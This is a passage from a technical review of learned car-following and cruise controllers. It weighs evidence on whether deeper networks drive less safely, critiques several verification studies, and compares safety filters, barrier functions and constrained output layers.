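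The published method also has a flaw. Xiang and Shao define 1.0234 as the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, but they widen the small network's range by only half of it on each side. If the small network commanded exactly 0 and the large one 1.0234 m/s², the large network's command would fall outside the widened range. Half would be correct if 1.0234 were the full width of a range of differences centred on zero, but they don't define it that way. Using the full value would repair the argument but give a looser result.

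Using the smaller network saves time, but the study doesn't show how much of that saving comes from removing layers, because the smaller network has 10 neurons instead of 100 as well as three fewer layers. The study also doesn't suggest that the smaller network is safer, since it only bounds how far the two networks' outputs can differ.

### Less safe or harder to prove safe

A controller is less safe if it causes more collisions, or more serious ones, in the conditions where people use it. It is harder to prove safe if a verification tool needs more time to check it or returns "unknown" more often. A large network may drive flawlessly even if its proof never finishes. Prebet and colleagues checked their smaller network in 1.9 hours, about half the time their first one took, but it was still unsafe.

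A manufacturer may still have good reason to choose the smaller network for the evidence it can provide, even if the larger one crashed less often. A proof that finishes can go into the safety case, and developers can use a counterexample to find what to fix.

Testing whether depth itself makes driving less safe also requires separating it from the number of neurons and parameters. Four networks with three inputs show how these can vary:

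| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 481 |
| 3 | 32 | 96 | 2,273 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 | 491 |
| 1 | 454 | 454 | 2,271 |

If linear pieces cause the problem, the two networks with 96 neurons should behave similarly and the one with 454 should be worst. If overfitting causes it, the two networks with over 2,000 parameters should be affected about equally. If sensitivity multiplies from layer to layer, both three-layer networks should do worse than both single-layer ones. Comparing only the first two rows, Wu and Work's pair, could not distinguish overfitting from sensitivity, because either could explain a worse result for the deeper network.

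## Do experiments show that extra layers make driving less safe?

The published claim about layers comes from one sentence in a literature review, where Li and colleagues write that, when a network controls a car, "the addition of more layers may lead to less safe behavior". They cite one source for this, a four-page paper from 2012.

### The source of the claim

In *Neural Network based ACC for Optimized safety and comfort*, Cherian and Sathiyan (2012) compared three types of network as cruise controllers. The first was a back-propagation network, the ordinary layered kind. The second was a radial basis network, in which each hidden neuron responds most strongly when the inputs are close to a stored point. The third was a generalized regression network, which averages the outputs of its training examples, giving most weight to those nearest the current input.

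According to their abstract, the back-propagation network tracked speed better "during safety conditions" and the radial basis network did best "during comfort conditions". The abstract doesn't include the number of layers or neurons, or any collision counts. The full paper may also have varied depth, but a comparison between types of network is not evidence about depth. Tracking a target speed well also doesn't show that a controller avoids collisions.

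One paragraph after the claim about layers, Li and colleagues describe the same paper differently, writing that increasing the number of neurons made driving more comfortable but less safe, and made the speed deviate more. A designer can add neurons to an existing layer without making the network deeper, so even a sound result about neurons would not support the claim about layers.

The two descriptions may have the same origin. A radial basis network often needs more hidden neurons than a back-propagation network for the same task. If that was true here, "the radial basis network was more comfortable and the back-propagation network tracked speed better" could have been restated as "more neurons give comfort at the expense of safety", and then as "more layers are less safe". This is a guess, but it fits the abstract well.

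### Three copies of a production controller

Demarchi and colleagues at the University of Genoa made a more direct comparison by training networks of different depths on the same cruise-control task. The networks imitate a production ACC function whose code the researchers treated as a black box. Each network takes the car's own speed, the relative speed and the gap, and outputs an acceleration.

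Demarchi and colleagues trained the networks on the function's responses to random inputs. The car's speed ranged from 0 to 50 m/s, the relative speed from −50 to 50 m/s and the gap from 0 to 150 m. The function also has two settings, a minimum time headway and an extra safety margin in metres. They made 16 data sets of a million examples each, one for each combination of four headways and four margins. They trained three network shapes on every data set and published results for a headway of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 5 m.

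They then used their verification tool, NeVer2, to check three properties:

- **Output range:** the acceleration always stays between −3 and 1 m/s², the limits of the production function.
- **Too close:** the network never accelerates when the gap is shorter than the safety distance.
- **Far away:** the network never brakes when the gap is longer than the safety distance.

All three networks passed the output-range check but failed both distance checks. The distance failures are unsurprising because the required sign of the acceleration changes exactly at the safety distance, so a network fails if it outputs even 0.01 m/s² just inside that distance.

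Demarchi and colleagues therefore repeated the checks with a tolerance of 20 m, which excludes states close to the boundary. The table gives the results of the exact analysis with this tolerance. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Total neurons | Parameters | Never accelerates when too close | Never brakes when far away | Time to check output range |
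|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10 | 30 | 301 | Failed | Proved | 6 s |
| 50, 40 | 90 | 2,281 | Failed | Failed | 52 s |
| 20, 20, 20, 10 | 70 | 1,141 | Proved | Failed | 27 s |

Only the deepest network was proved not to accelerate when too close, which is the more obvious danger. The network with the most parameters failed both checks. Taken at face value, these results count against the claim that extra layers make driving less safe, and slightly in favour of the claim that extra parameters do.

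### What the distance checks tested

It is less clear what the deepest network was proved to do, because the printed formula doesn't match the definition that comes with it. Demarchi and colleagues define the safety distance as the headway multiplied by the car's own speed, plus the margin. In the formula for the check, they multiply the headway by the relative speed instead:

1.5 × relative speed + 5 ≥ gap + tolerance

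If this is a misprint and the tool used the car's own speed, the proof is useful. It would show that at 30 m/s the deepest network never accelerates at a gap of 30 m or less, a headway of one second.

If the tool used the formula as printed, the proof shows almost nothing about safety. Demarchi and colleagues define relative speed as the lead car's speed minus the following car's, so it is positive when the lead car is pulling away. With a tolerance of 20 m, the condition can then hold only if the lead car is pulling away by at least 10 m/s. Accelerating behind such a car is usually harmless, so the two networks that failed may not have behaved unsafely.

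The sign could also be reversed, so that a positive value means the gap is shrinking. The proof would then cover urgent situations, where the gap closes at 10 m/s or more, but not a car that follows too closely at a steady speed.

A worse problem is that the far-away check can fail a network for braking when it needs to. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 70 m behind a stationary one, has to brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop in time. Under all three interpretations of the formula, this state counts as far away, so a network passes only if it does not brake there. The proof that the smallest network passes is therefore a reason for concern, and the deepest network may have failed because it braked when it should have.

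Some of the failures may also lie in states that cannot occur on a road. For example, if the following car's speed is 10 m/s and the relative speed is −50 m/s, the lead car is reversing at 40 m/s. The lead car is reversing in about a quarter of the combinations in the stated ranges. Demarchi and colleagues don't describe the states in which each network failed, so readers can't separate failures in impossible states from those in realistic ones.

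A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show in how many states a network breaks a rule. A network that breaks it in one state in a million gets the same result as one that breaks it in half of all states. The networks copy an existing function, so a perfect copy would break the rule wherever the original does. Demarchi and colleagues do not report whether the original passes.

### One network of each shape

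The comparison would be limited even with perfect checks, because it covers only three networks. Demarchi and colleagues do not report retraining any of the three architectures on the same data from different random starting weights. They write that the results on the other 15 data sets were consistent with the published ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but they don't say whether the deepest network was the one that passed each time.

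Chance could easily produce the published pattern. If exactly one of three equally good networks passed the too-close check, it would be the deepest one a third of the time. The study also has no closed-loop test, so it doesn't show whether any of the three networks would hit the car ahead.

The running times are more informative, although they measure how long it takes to prove properties of the networks, not how safely they drive. The exact analysis took about twice as long to check the output range of the two-layer network with 90 neurons as that of the four-layer network with 70. The fastest approximate analysis took less time on the two-layer network (5.9 seconds) than on the four-layer one (9.5 seconds). This is probably because both methods have to process every layer, but only the exact one splits the problem at undecided neurons.

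Depth may also have made the approximation less useful. NeVer2 proved the smallest network's far-away property after treating just one neuron exactly. For the deepest network's too-close property, treating two neurons exactly was not enough, and only the full exact analysis succeeded. The growth of errors from layer to layer, described earlier, could explain this difference, but the two proofs concern different properties, so depth may not be the reason.

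### A safety filter with more layers

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) did vary depth at constant width and measured safety in closed loop, but with a different vehicle. Its network learns from recorded trips alone to score how safe a state is. A safety filter then adjusts the vehicle's commands as little as possible to keep it out of states with a negative score. The network whose depth varies is therefore part of the filter and does not choose the commands by itself.

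The vehicle moves across a simulated square at a constant speed. It can't brake, so it has to steer around a stationary round obstacle in the middle. The safety rate is the percentage of trials in which the vehicle stays safe throughout.

| Neurons per layer | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 98.28 ± 0.54 | 98.04 ± 0.30 | not tested |
| 96 | 97.18 ± 0.41 | 97.36 ± 0.22 | not tested |
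| 64 | 96.96 ± 1.21 | 97.12 ± 0.23 | not tested |
| 48 | not tested | 96.54 ± 1.62 | 96.82 ± 1.24 |

An extra layer lowered the safety rate slightly at a width of 256 and raised it slightly at the other three widths. All four differences are well within the stated uncertainty. Width seems to have mattered more, since the two-layer network's safety rate fell by 1.3 percentage points when its width fell from 256 to 64, although the uncertainty is large there too. If the trend is real, it goes against the claim that more neurons make a controller less safe.

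The extra layer also added neurons and, at a width of 256, raised the number of parameters from about 67,000 to about 133,000. Overfitting, extra linear pieces and sharper reactions could therefore all have made the deeper network less safe, yet its safety rate hardly changed. The added capacity may also have helped enough to offset any harm, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

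The test is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. At a width of 256, the failure rate was 1.72% with two layers and 1.96% with three. If the ± figures are standard errors, as they are in another test by Tayal and colleagues, the difference of 0.24 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −1.0 to 1.5. The three-layer network's failure rate could then be anywhere from less than half to almost twice that of the two-layer network. Twice as many failures would be serious for a car, even though the difference looks small when the safety rate is near 98%.

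### Steering from camera images

In one set of simulations, deeper networks generally imitated a human driver's steering better than shallower ones, although the most complex network was not the best. Each was a convolutional network that learned from the driver's example to choose a steering angle based on images from cameras on the car. The networks differed in the number of convolutional layers and the size of the filters, the small sets of weights that slide across the image.

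This result transfers poorly to car-following. An image contains thousands of pixels, and a network needs several stages to turn them into edges, then lane markings, then the direction of the road. A car-following controller receives only three numbers, the gap and two speeds, so it doesn't need those stages and has less to gain from extra layers. The steering comparison also measured how well the networks imitated a driver, and FollowNet showed that in car-following this can be a poor predictor of collisions.

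Wu and Work's comparison of wide and deep car-following networks is more relevant to the question. The deeper network again did better, with a smaller error far outside the training data, but it also had almost five times as many parameters.

### How well the claim holds up

The claim that extra layers make a learned cruise controller less safe is unproven. The abstract of the source cited for it is about types of network, and the experiments described here don't show the predicted harm. In the Genoa study, the deepest network passed the check most relevant to safety, if the formula was a misprint. In the obstacle test, an extra layer made no measurable difference.

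These results don't refute the claim either, because none of the experiments counted collisions for car-following networks that differed only in depth. The published results for Teuber and colleagues' two- and four-layer networks don't allow a comparison.

Li and colleagues wrote only that more layers "may" lead to less safe behaviour. This is reasonable, because extra layers can make a controller react more sharply or fit more noise. But it shouldn't become a design rule, because it gives a developer no evidence that removing layers would make a car safer. Shallow networks can be unsafe too. Researchers checked the code of a controller with one hidden layer of 30 neurons and found that it was unsafe.

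### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would change depth while controlling the number of parameters in one series of networks and the number of neurons in another. For networks with three inputs, one output and layers of equal width, these eight shapes would work:

| Hidden layers | Equal parameters: neurons per layer | Total neurons | Parameters | Equal neurons: neurons per layer | Total neurons | Parameters |
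|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | 455 | 2,276 | 96 | 96 | 481 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 | 2,296 | 48 | 96 | 2,593 |
| 4 | 26 | 104 | 2,237 | 24 | 96 | 1,921 |
| 8 | 17 | 136 | 2,228 | 12 | 96 | 1,153 |

In the equal-neuron series, the number of parameters falls as the network grows from two layers to eight, so if collisions rise over that range, neither the number of neurons nor the number of parameters can explain it. If collisions jump between one layer and two and then fall, parameters are the more likely cause. The equal-parameter series tests the effect of linear pieces, since its single-layer network has by far the most neurons.

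Every network should train on the same car-following events, with the same loss and the same limit on computing time. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, should be tuned separately for each shape. A rate that suits two wide layers may fail with eight narrow ones, and the experiment would then measure the effect of bad tuning instead of the effect of shape. Each shape should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the researchers should choose the attempt with the lowest prediction error on separate validation events, without looking at collisions.

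Narrow deep networks can also fail in a way that has little to do with driving. If all 12 neurons in one layer are off for every input, the network outputs the same acceleration whatever the car ahead does. The researchers should count such networks separately and report results with and without them.

**Repetition.** The number of trained networks matters more here than the number of simulated trips. Suppose that retraining the same shape from new random weights typically multiplies or divides its collision rate by about 1.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two shapes, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly this many networks of each shape:

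| True increase in the collision rate | Networks of each shape |
|---|---|
| Twice as many collisions | 9 |
| 50% more | 24 |
| 20% more | 118 |

With 24 networks of each shape, the experiment would need 192 in total. This is feasible because the networks are tiny by modern standards. A short pilot could measure how much the collision rate varies between training runs, and the measured value could replace the assumed factor of 1.6.

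In the driving tests, each network should drive the same 10,000 simulated trips. If 1% of trips end in a collision, each network will have about 100 collisions, with a random error of about 10%. That error is small compared with the variation between training runs. Some lead cars should replay recorded motion that was not used in training, and others should make emergency stops within stated limits.

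All trips should start in states from which full braking would avoid a collision, so that every crash can be attributed to the network. The simulator also needs short time steps, because coarse ones made some avoidable crashes look unavoidable in the tests by Prebet and colleagues. The researchers should record the closing speed at each impact and the average headway in ordinary driving. Otherwise a network could score well on safety by staying 600 m behind the car ahead, as one of the retrained followers did in the adversarial tests.

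The number of collisions depends on which trips the researchers choose, so they should also measure the share of states in the safe invariant set where each network's command would take the car out of the set. Counting counterexample regions would not measure this, because the regions vary so much in size.

Random sampling is enough to estimate this share. If the true value is 1%, a million sampled states estimate it to within about 0.02 percentage points. Proving that a network has no unsafe states still requires a verification tool.

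If deeper networks do crash more often, two additional runs could help explain why. In the first, the researchers could limit the norm of each layer during training. If the extra collisions disappear while the prediction error stays about the same, sharper reactions are the probable cause. In the second, they could train on 500 events instead of several thousand. If overfitting is responsible, the gap in collisions between deeper and shallower networks should grow.

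Repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning would show whether the effect of depth depends on the training method. This is worth doing because FollowNet's reinforcement-learning network had no collisions. If extra layers made driving less safe only under imitation learning, that would be a reason to change the training before removing layers.

The researchers should decide how large a difference would matter before they see any results. One reasonable threshold is 50% more collisions with eight layers than with one, in both series. With 24 networks of each shape and the variation assumed above, a measured ratio of 1.0 would have a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 1.33, which would exclude an effect that large. A ratio of 2.0 would have an interval of about 1.5 to 2.7, which would support the claim that extra layers make driving less safe for this kind of network.

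The time each proof takes and whether it finishes belong in a separate column of the results, because they measure how hard it is to prove the controller safe, not how the car drives.

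## Which designs make a learned controller easier to assure, and at what cost?

Nobody has shown that removing layers makes a learned controller safer, but a developer can change other parts of the design. Training can penalise unreasonable responses. A final layer can keep the acceleration within limits, or a separate safety filter can override dangerous commands. The network can also adjust a classical controller instead of commanding the acceleration itself. These designs differ mainly in how much someone can prove about the car's behaviour without understanding the network's weights.

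### Penalising slopes with the wrong sign

Li and colleagues built the three slope conditions described earlier into the training of their network, RACER. The training loss is the average over all examples of

(recorded a − network's a)² + λ₁·max(0, ∂a/∂v) + λ₂·max(0, −∂a/∂s) + λ₃·max(0, ∂a/∂Δv)

A slope with the right sign adds no penalty. If the acceleration rises by 0.02 m/s² for each extra m/s of the car's own speed, the slope has the wrong sign and the penalty is 0.02·λ₁. The weights λ set how much a wrong slope counts relative to a prediction error.

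Li and colleagues compared RACER with a plain network, a physics-informed network and a linear rule. Training penalises the physics-informed network for departing from the linear rule. All three networks have five recurrent layers of 64 units, despite the paper's warning about adding layers. The table gives the typical error in the gap when each model drove a simulated follower behind a recorded lead car.

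| ACC setting | RACER | Physics-informed network | Plain network | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest gap | 0.26 m | 0.27 m | 0.31 m | 1.47 m |
| Shortest gap, smoothed accelerations | 0.30 m | 0.42 m | 0.56 m | 1.49 m |
| Longest gap | 0.39 m | 2.57 m | Crashed | 22.76 m |

RACER was the most accurate in all three tests, but the data set covers only about ten minutes of driving behind a lead car that followed a planned speed profile. RACER also receives the current speed, gap and relative speed through a second input that the other networks lack, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

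The second input also weakens the check on the slopes, because Li and colleagues measure them only through that input. On the road, a growing gap also changes the recent readings that the recurrent layers receive, and the response to those readings could have the wrong sign.

A controller with correct slopes can still collide, because the slopes constrain the direction of a response but not its size. The weakly braking follower fitted to human driving showed this. A controller that always outputs zero acceleration also meets all three conditions, yet it drives into a stationary car. The linear rule in the table has the right signs in every state because all its gains are positive, but on the longest setting it still followed more closely than the real car did.

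Correct signs could still help with testing. Suppose a three-input controller has the right signs everywhere and does not accelerate in a test at 30 m/s with a gap of 67 m and no speed difference. It then cannot accelerate at a shorter gap, a higher speed or a higher closing speed. A test at 67 m would therefore be evidence about 50 m, as it is for a hand-written rule. This requires a proof that the signs hold throughout the range, which a penalty at the training examples cannot provide.

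### Keeping the acceleration inside an interval

Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, limit the size of the response directly. Most of them worked at the carmaker Porsche. Their network, ConstraintNet, receives a permitted interval from a_min to a_max along with each state. Its last layer has no adjustable weights. It converts the previous layer's outputs into a fraction p between 0 and 1, and then computes

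a = p·a_min + (1 − p)·a_max

If the interval runs from −4 to −1 m/s² and p is 0.25, the car brakes at 1.75 m/s². No value of p can make it brake at less than 1 m/s². This limit applies for any weights and any number of layers, so it still holds after retraining and needs no verification tool.

The interval comes from outside the network. According to Brosowsky and colleagues, it could come from a human expert, a rule-based model or a second neural network, although a second network would itself need assuring. For ACC, they propose calculating the upper limit, a_max, as the highest acceleration from which the car can still brake without exceeding set limits on deceleration and jerk or coming closer than a minimum distance. They take the lower limit from ISO 15622, which restricts how hard an ACC system may brake.

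The calculation assumes the lead car keeps its current acceleration. Suppose both cars are travelling at a steady 30 m/s, 20 m apart. Since the gap is not shrinking, the follower is allowed to hold its speed. If the lead car then makes an emergency stop, the follower needs the 37.5 m gap calculated earlier to avoid a crash, so it will hit the lead car even though every command stayed inside the interval. A developer could instead base the interval on the worst case used by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but the follower would then have to keep the longer gaps their formula requires.

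Sometimes no safe interval of accelerations exists. In Regulation 171's cut-in test, the car must brake at 4.6 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. If the lower limit on acceleration is −4 m/s², the controller can't brake hard enough, and the designer has to decide which system takes over.

Brosowsky and colleagues report no driving results, so their paper does not show whether this design worsens driving. A later study of safety filters, whose results appear below, tested a very similar layer.

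### Safety cages

A safety filter leaves the network unchanged and corrects its commands. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues built two simple filters in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, one based on time headway (the gap divided by the following car's speed) and one on time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). Time to collision is not enough on its own. If two cars are 5 m apart and both travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is not closing, but the headway is only 0.17 seconds.

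When either measure falls below a threshold, the cages require a minimum amount of braking. The network's output runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full accelerator), and the car receives

command = min(network's output, cages' output)

The cages therefore act only if the network is braking too little.

Kuutti and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a simulator's built-in driver, using two hours of driving in which the lead car never braked harder than 2 m/s². They then tested each network for ten simulated hours, with slippery roads and an emergency stop at 3 to 6 m/s² about once an hour. They left the smaller network untuned so that the cages would have something to correct.

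| Network | Collisions | Commands overridden | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10 neurons, no cages | 6 | None | 0 s |
| One layer of 10 neurons, with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| The same, retrained on the cages' corrections | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |
| Three layers of 50 neurons, with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |

The 360 overrides interrupted the network for only 14.4 seconds in total. Kuutti and colleagues retrained the network with the cages' braking commands added to the training data as correct answers, which cut the overrides by almost half.

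This evidence comes from simulation and is not a proof. The ten hours of simulated driving included only about ten emergency stops, and ten stops without a collision are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% per stop. Kuutti and colleagues also tuned the thresholds to avoid collisions while limiting unnecessary interventions. A similar device can be proved safe, as the brake state in the automaton study was, within that study's model.

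The cages never acted on the network in the last row, which is very probably the imitation follower that later crashed in 11,227 of 50,000 adversarial drives. The training method, the target headway and the lowest headway in ten clean hours all match. A filter that never intervenes in ordinary tests may therefore still be necessary, though we can't tell from this test whether the cages would have prevented those crashes.

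The deeper network was also safer here, but it had 5,401 parameters to the shallower one's 61 and was better tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a filter a mathematical condition in place of tuned thresholds. It is a formula h that is positive inside a chosen safe set of states and zero at the edge. In a common form, the condition on each command is

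rate of change of h ≥ −c·h

where c is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A car whose commands always meet this condition never leaves the safe set.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, applied this to cruise control behind a lead car at a constant 16 m/s. They chose h = s − 1.8·v, so the safe set contains every state with a headway of at least 1.8 seconds. The gap shrinks at the closing speed, and the required gap changes by 1.8 m for every 1 m/s of speed, so the condition becomes

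a ≤ (c·h − Δv) / 1.8

Suppose c is 0.5 per second and a car travelling at 20 m/s is closing on the car ahead at 4 m/s. At a gap of 46 m, h is 10 and the car may accelerate at up to 0.56 m/s². At 38 m, h is 2 and the car must brake at 1.67 m/s² or more. The filter passes any command that meets the limit and changes any other command to the nearest allowed value.

Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the car always has some command that meets the barrier condition, but this fails for fast cars under their own figures. At 30 m/s, with a gap of 54 m and a closing speed of 14 m/s, the barrier function h is zero and the car must brake at 7.8 m/s² to meet the condition. Their vehicle model allows only 5.5 m/s² at that speed. The same problem arises at the edge of the safe set at any speed above 25 m/s. The car would not crash, because slowing to 16 m/s would use only about 20 m of the gap, but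 it would break the headway rule that the filter is meant to enforce. An assessor therefore has to check the barrier function as well as the code that applies it.

Yang and colleagues compared several controllers over 20-second trips. Their cost function penalises deviation from a desired speed of 30 m/s and adds a small penalty for control effort, so lower is better. The lead car travels at 16 m/s, so a good follower should settle at that speed.

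| Controller | Stayed safe | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a filter | No | 640.3 | 0.04 s |
| The same network, filter added after training | Yes | 818.2 | 0.36 s |
| Network trained through the filter | Yes | 258.3 | 0.35 s |
| Network choosing a point in the permitted range | Yes | 270.9 | 0.28 s |
| Middle of the permitted range, no network | Yes | 734.8 | 0.26 s |
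| Model predictive control | Yes | 269.3 | 3.11 s |

When the network is trained through the filter, the training algorithm accounts for each correction as it adjusts the weights, so the network can learn commands that lead to good driving after the filter has acted. This slowed training from 0.03 seconds per pass to 11 seconds.

The costs appear to be sums over 200 steps of 0.1 seconds each. If so, 818.2 corresponds to driving about 20 m/s below the desired speed, or roughly 10 m/s behind a lead car doing 16 m/s. The filter added after training kept the car safe but made it drive far too slowly. Such a filter picks the nearest safe command at each moment without accounting for how that choice affects the rest of the trip.

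The filter accounts for only part of the poor result. Without it, the network's average cost was 640.3, which is 382 higher than that of the network trained through the filter. Adding the filter raised the cost by another 178. The averages cover only five starting states, so the small advantage over predictive control may be due to chance.

In a second test, on aircraft collision avoidance, predictive control scored 1,346.8 (lower is better), the network trained through the filter scored 1,900.7, and the network with a filter added afterwards scored 2,557.6. Training through the filter helped in both tests, but it matched predictive control only on the cruise-control task.

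The network that chooses a point in the permitted range uses nearly the same mechanism as ConstraintNet. Its cost of 270.9 suggests that limiting a network's outputs need not make driving much worse, as long as it trains with the limits in place.

### Training with a filter, then driving without it

A filter used only during training would add no computation on the road. Cao and Borrelli (2026) tried this in simulated car racing in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*. Their filter accepts an action only if, in a short prediction, the car could then stay on the track with a backup manoeuvre of braking and steering to the centre.

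Training follows each ordinary imitation step with up to eight safety steps. In a safety step, the filter finds a safe action close to the network's own, and training moves the network's output towards it. Cao and Borrelli keep the two kinds of step separate because a combined loss has to balance them. If the loss adds a penalty for the squared distance outside the safe set, the penalty's gradient shrinks to zero at the set's edge. The imitation term still pushes the output towards the recorded action there, so it can hold the output slightly outside the set.

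An episode counted as a violation if the car left the permitted track area or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. No filter was active in these tests of the trained networks:

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of an expert corrected by the filter | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
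| Combined loss, best weight | 21 of 360 (6%) | 5.136 s |
| Separate safety steps | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

The fall from 15% to 1% is a large improvement and did not lengthen lap times, but the 1% is a measured rate, not a guarantee. Cao and Borrelli trained six networks with the separate steps, and two of them produced all seven violations. A network with no violations in its 120 episodes could still have a true violation rate of up to 2.5%.

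Their theory covers only the states in the training data, and they acknowledge that its conditions do not hold in racing. The improvement seems to come from the data. As in DAgger, the partly trained network helped choose the states in the training set, and the safety steps led the network to more useful ones.

Cao and Borrelli call a filter at run time "a sensible fallback". In their tests, the expert controller violated the limits in 31 of 120 episodes without the filter and in none with it, and the filter made its laps only about 1% slower. For a cruise controller, the method might be most useful for reducing how often a permanent filter has to intervene, though the racing results cannot show how well it would do this.

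### A network that tunes a linear controller

A filter against collisions does not stop a row of cars from amplifying speed changes. Yi, Xu and Wang, in *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control*, published in January 2026, address that problem by combining learned and classical control. Their network chooses three gains at every control cycle, and a linear controller uses them to compute

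a = q·(s − D) − p·Δv + k·(lead car's acceleration)

The first two terms are the same as in the linear follower described earlier. The third uses the lead car's acceleration, which reaches the controller 0.2 seconds late. The desired gap D is 2 m plus the distance travelled in 1.1 seconds.

For fixed gains with a positive q, the third term extends the earlier string-stability condition for slow waves to

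H·p + H²·q/2 + k ≥ 1

With a desired headway H of 1.1 seconds and the earlier gains of p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the first two terms add up to 0.72, so k must be at least 0.28. Another condition covers faster waves and the car's own lag. If the network's gains fail, a search program tries nearby values until it finds a set that passes.

Yi and colleagues trained the network on 900 recorded pairs of cars from the I-80 motorway and tested it on another 386. They divided the overall size of the follower's accelerations by that of the lead car's, so a ratio below 1 means that the follower drove more smoothly.

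| Follower | Average ratio | Trips with a ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network choosing gains | 0.71 | 98% |
| Network commanding acceleration, TD3 | 0.88 | 79% |
| Network commanding acceleration, DDPG | 0.94 | 87% |
| Linear controller with fixed gains | 1.01 | 7% |
| Human drivers | 1.04 | 48% |

Yi and colleagues also used TD3, a later version of DDPG, to train their own network. The results favour the combined design, but the fixed gains it was compared with did not meet the stability condition. A linear controller with well-chosen fixed gains that meet this condition would be a fairer comparison, so it remains unclear how much the network adds.

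The theoretical guarantee is also limited, because the proof assumes that the gains never change. The gains met the condition at every moment of the test, but that does not prove that a row of cars with changing gains is string stable. A playground swing comes to rest if the rider holds any one position, but it goes higher if the rider changes position at the right moments. Similarly, a network that reacts strongly in one part of a speed wave and weakly in another could amplify the wave.

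The safeguard on the gains also has weaknesses. If the search finds no suitable values within its limits, the controller uses the original gains. Yi and colleagues' analysis assumes that no gain is negative, yet their listed range runs from −2 to 2. With a gap gain of q = −0.1, p = 0.5, k = 0 and a lag of half a second, the printed condition is met, although the follower accelerates when it gets too close. The condition compares the size of waves, on the assumption that each car settles down by itself. Restricting the gap gain to positive values would remove this fault.

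Only the reward discourages collisions, by penalising a time to collision below 3 seconds. Yi and colleagues raised the weight of this penalty from one third to 0.6 and lowered the weights for comfort and efficiency to compensate. Their measure of time spent in danger fell from 0.32 to 0.19, while average headway rose from 1.41 to 1.45 seconds and mean squared jerk rose by about a third.

A developer who wants protection against collisions would still have to add a filter. But whenever the filter overrides the linear controller, the acceleration no longer follows the linear formula, so the string-stability proof no longer applies.

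### What remains to be certified

When a filter provides the safety guarantee, the safety argument does not depend on the network's weights, so adding layers or retraining the network cannot invalidate it. The filter can be a few lines of code that a reviewer can compare with the specification and the manufacturer can describe to an approval authority. This design avoids most of the difficulty of assuring learned controllers, including repeated retraining on counterexamples.

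The manufacturer still has to show that the filter's assumptions hold on the road, including how strong the brakes are, how quickly they respond and how hard the lead car can brake. The filter must also have a safe command available in every state it is meant to protect, which the 1.8-second barrier function did not. The filter usually relies on the same sensors as the network, so if the radar misses a stationary lorry, both will treat the road as empty.

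The safety cages and the barrier-function filter do not prevent unnecessary braking, because they only limit acceleration from above. If the network braked at 6 m/s² on a motorway with no traffic ahead, neither would intervene, and the driver behind might hit the car. ConstraintNet's lower limit on acceleration reduces this danger but does not remove it, because braking within that limit can still be unnecessary. Regulation 171 compares the overall level of risk with that of manual driving, so a manufacturer cannot ignore crashes from behind.

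The developer therefore still has to test the network again after each retraining, for example to measure how often it brakes without reason and how often the filter overrides it.

### What the network adds

In Yang and colleagues' results, the controller that always took the middle of the permitted range had a cost of 734.8, and the one that used a network to choose a point in that range had a cost of 270.9. Both had the same protection, so the difference is a rough estimate of the network's contribution.

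Predictive control achieved almost the same objective value without a network. The network's measurable advantage was that it needed only about a tenth of the computing time. That matters less for cruise control than for harder tasks, because Openpilot already runs predictive control on ordinary cars. Brosowsky and colleagues argue that a network also saves effort, because engineers who refine a classical follower keep adding special cases and parameters, which become tedious to tune. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effort saved.

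The filter's assumptions also determine how much control the network has. If the filter requires the 67.5 m gap from the earlier worst case at 30 m/s, it will spend most of a trip overriding a network trained to follow at one second. If it can assume that the follower brakes as hard as the lead car, the required gap falls to 30 m, and the network has many more safe commands available.

A manufacturer can test whether the network drives better than a simple hand-written rule, such as the IDM, by running each behind the same filter on the same trips and comparing headway, jerk, energy use and the number of overrides. If the network does not drive better, there is little reason to take on the extra work of testing it after every retraining.
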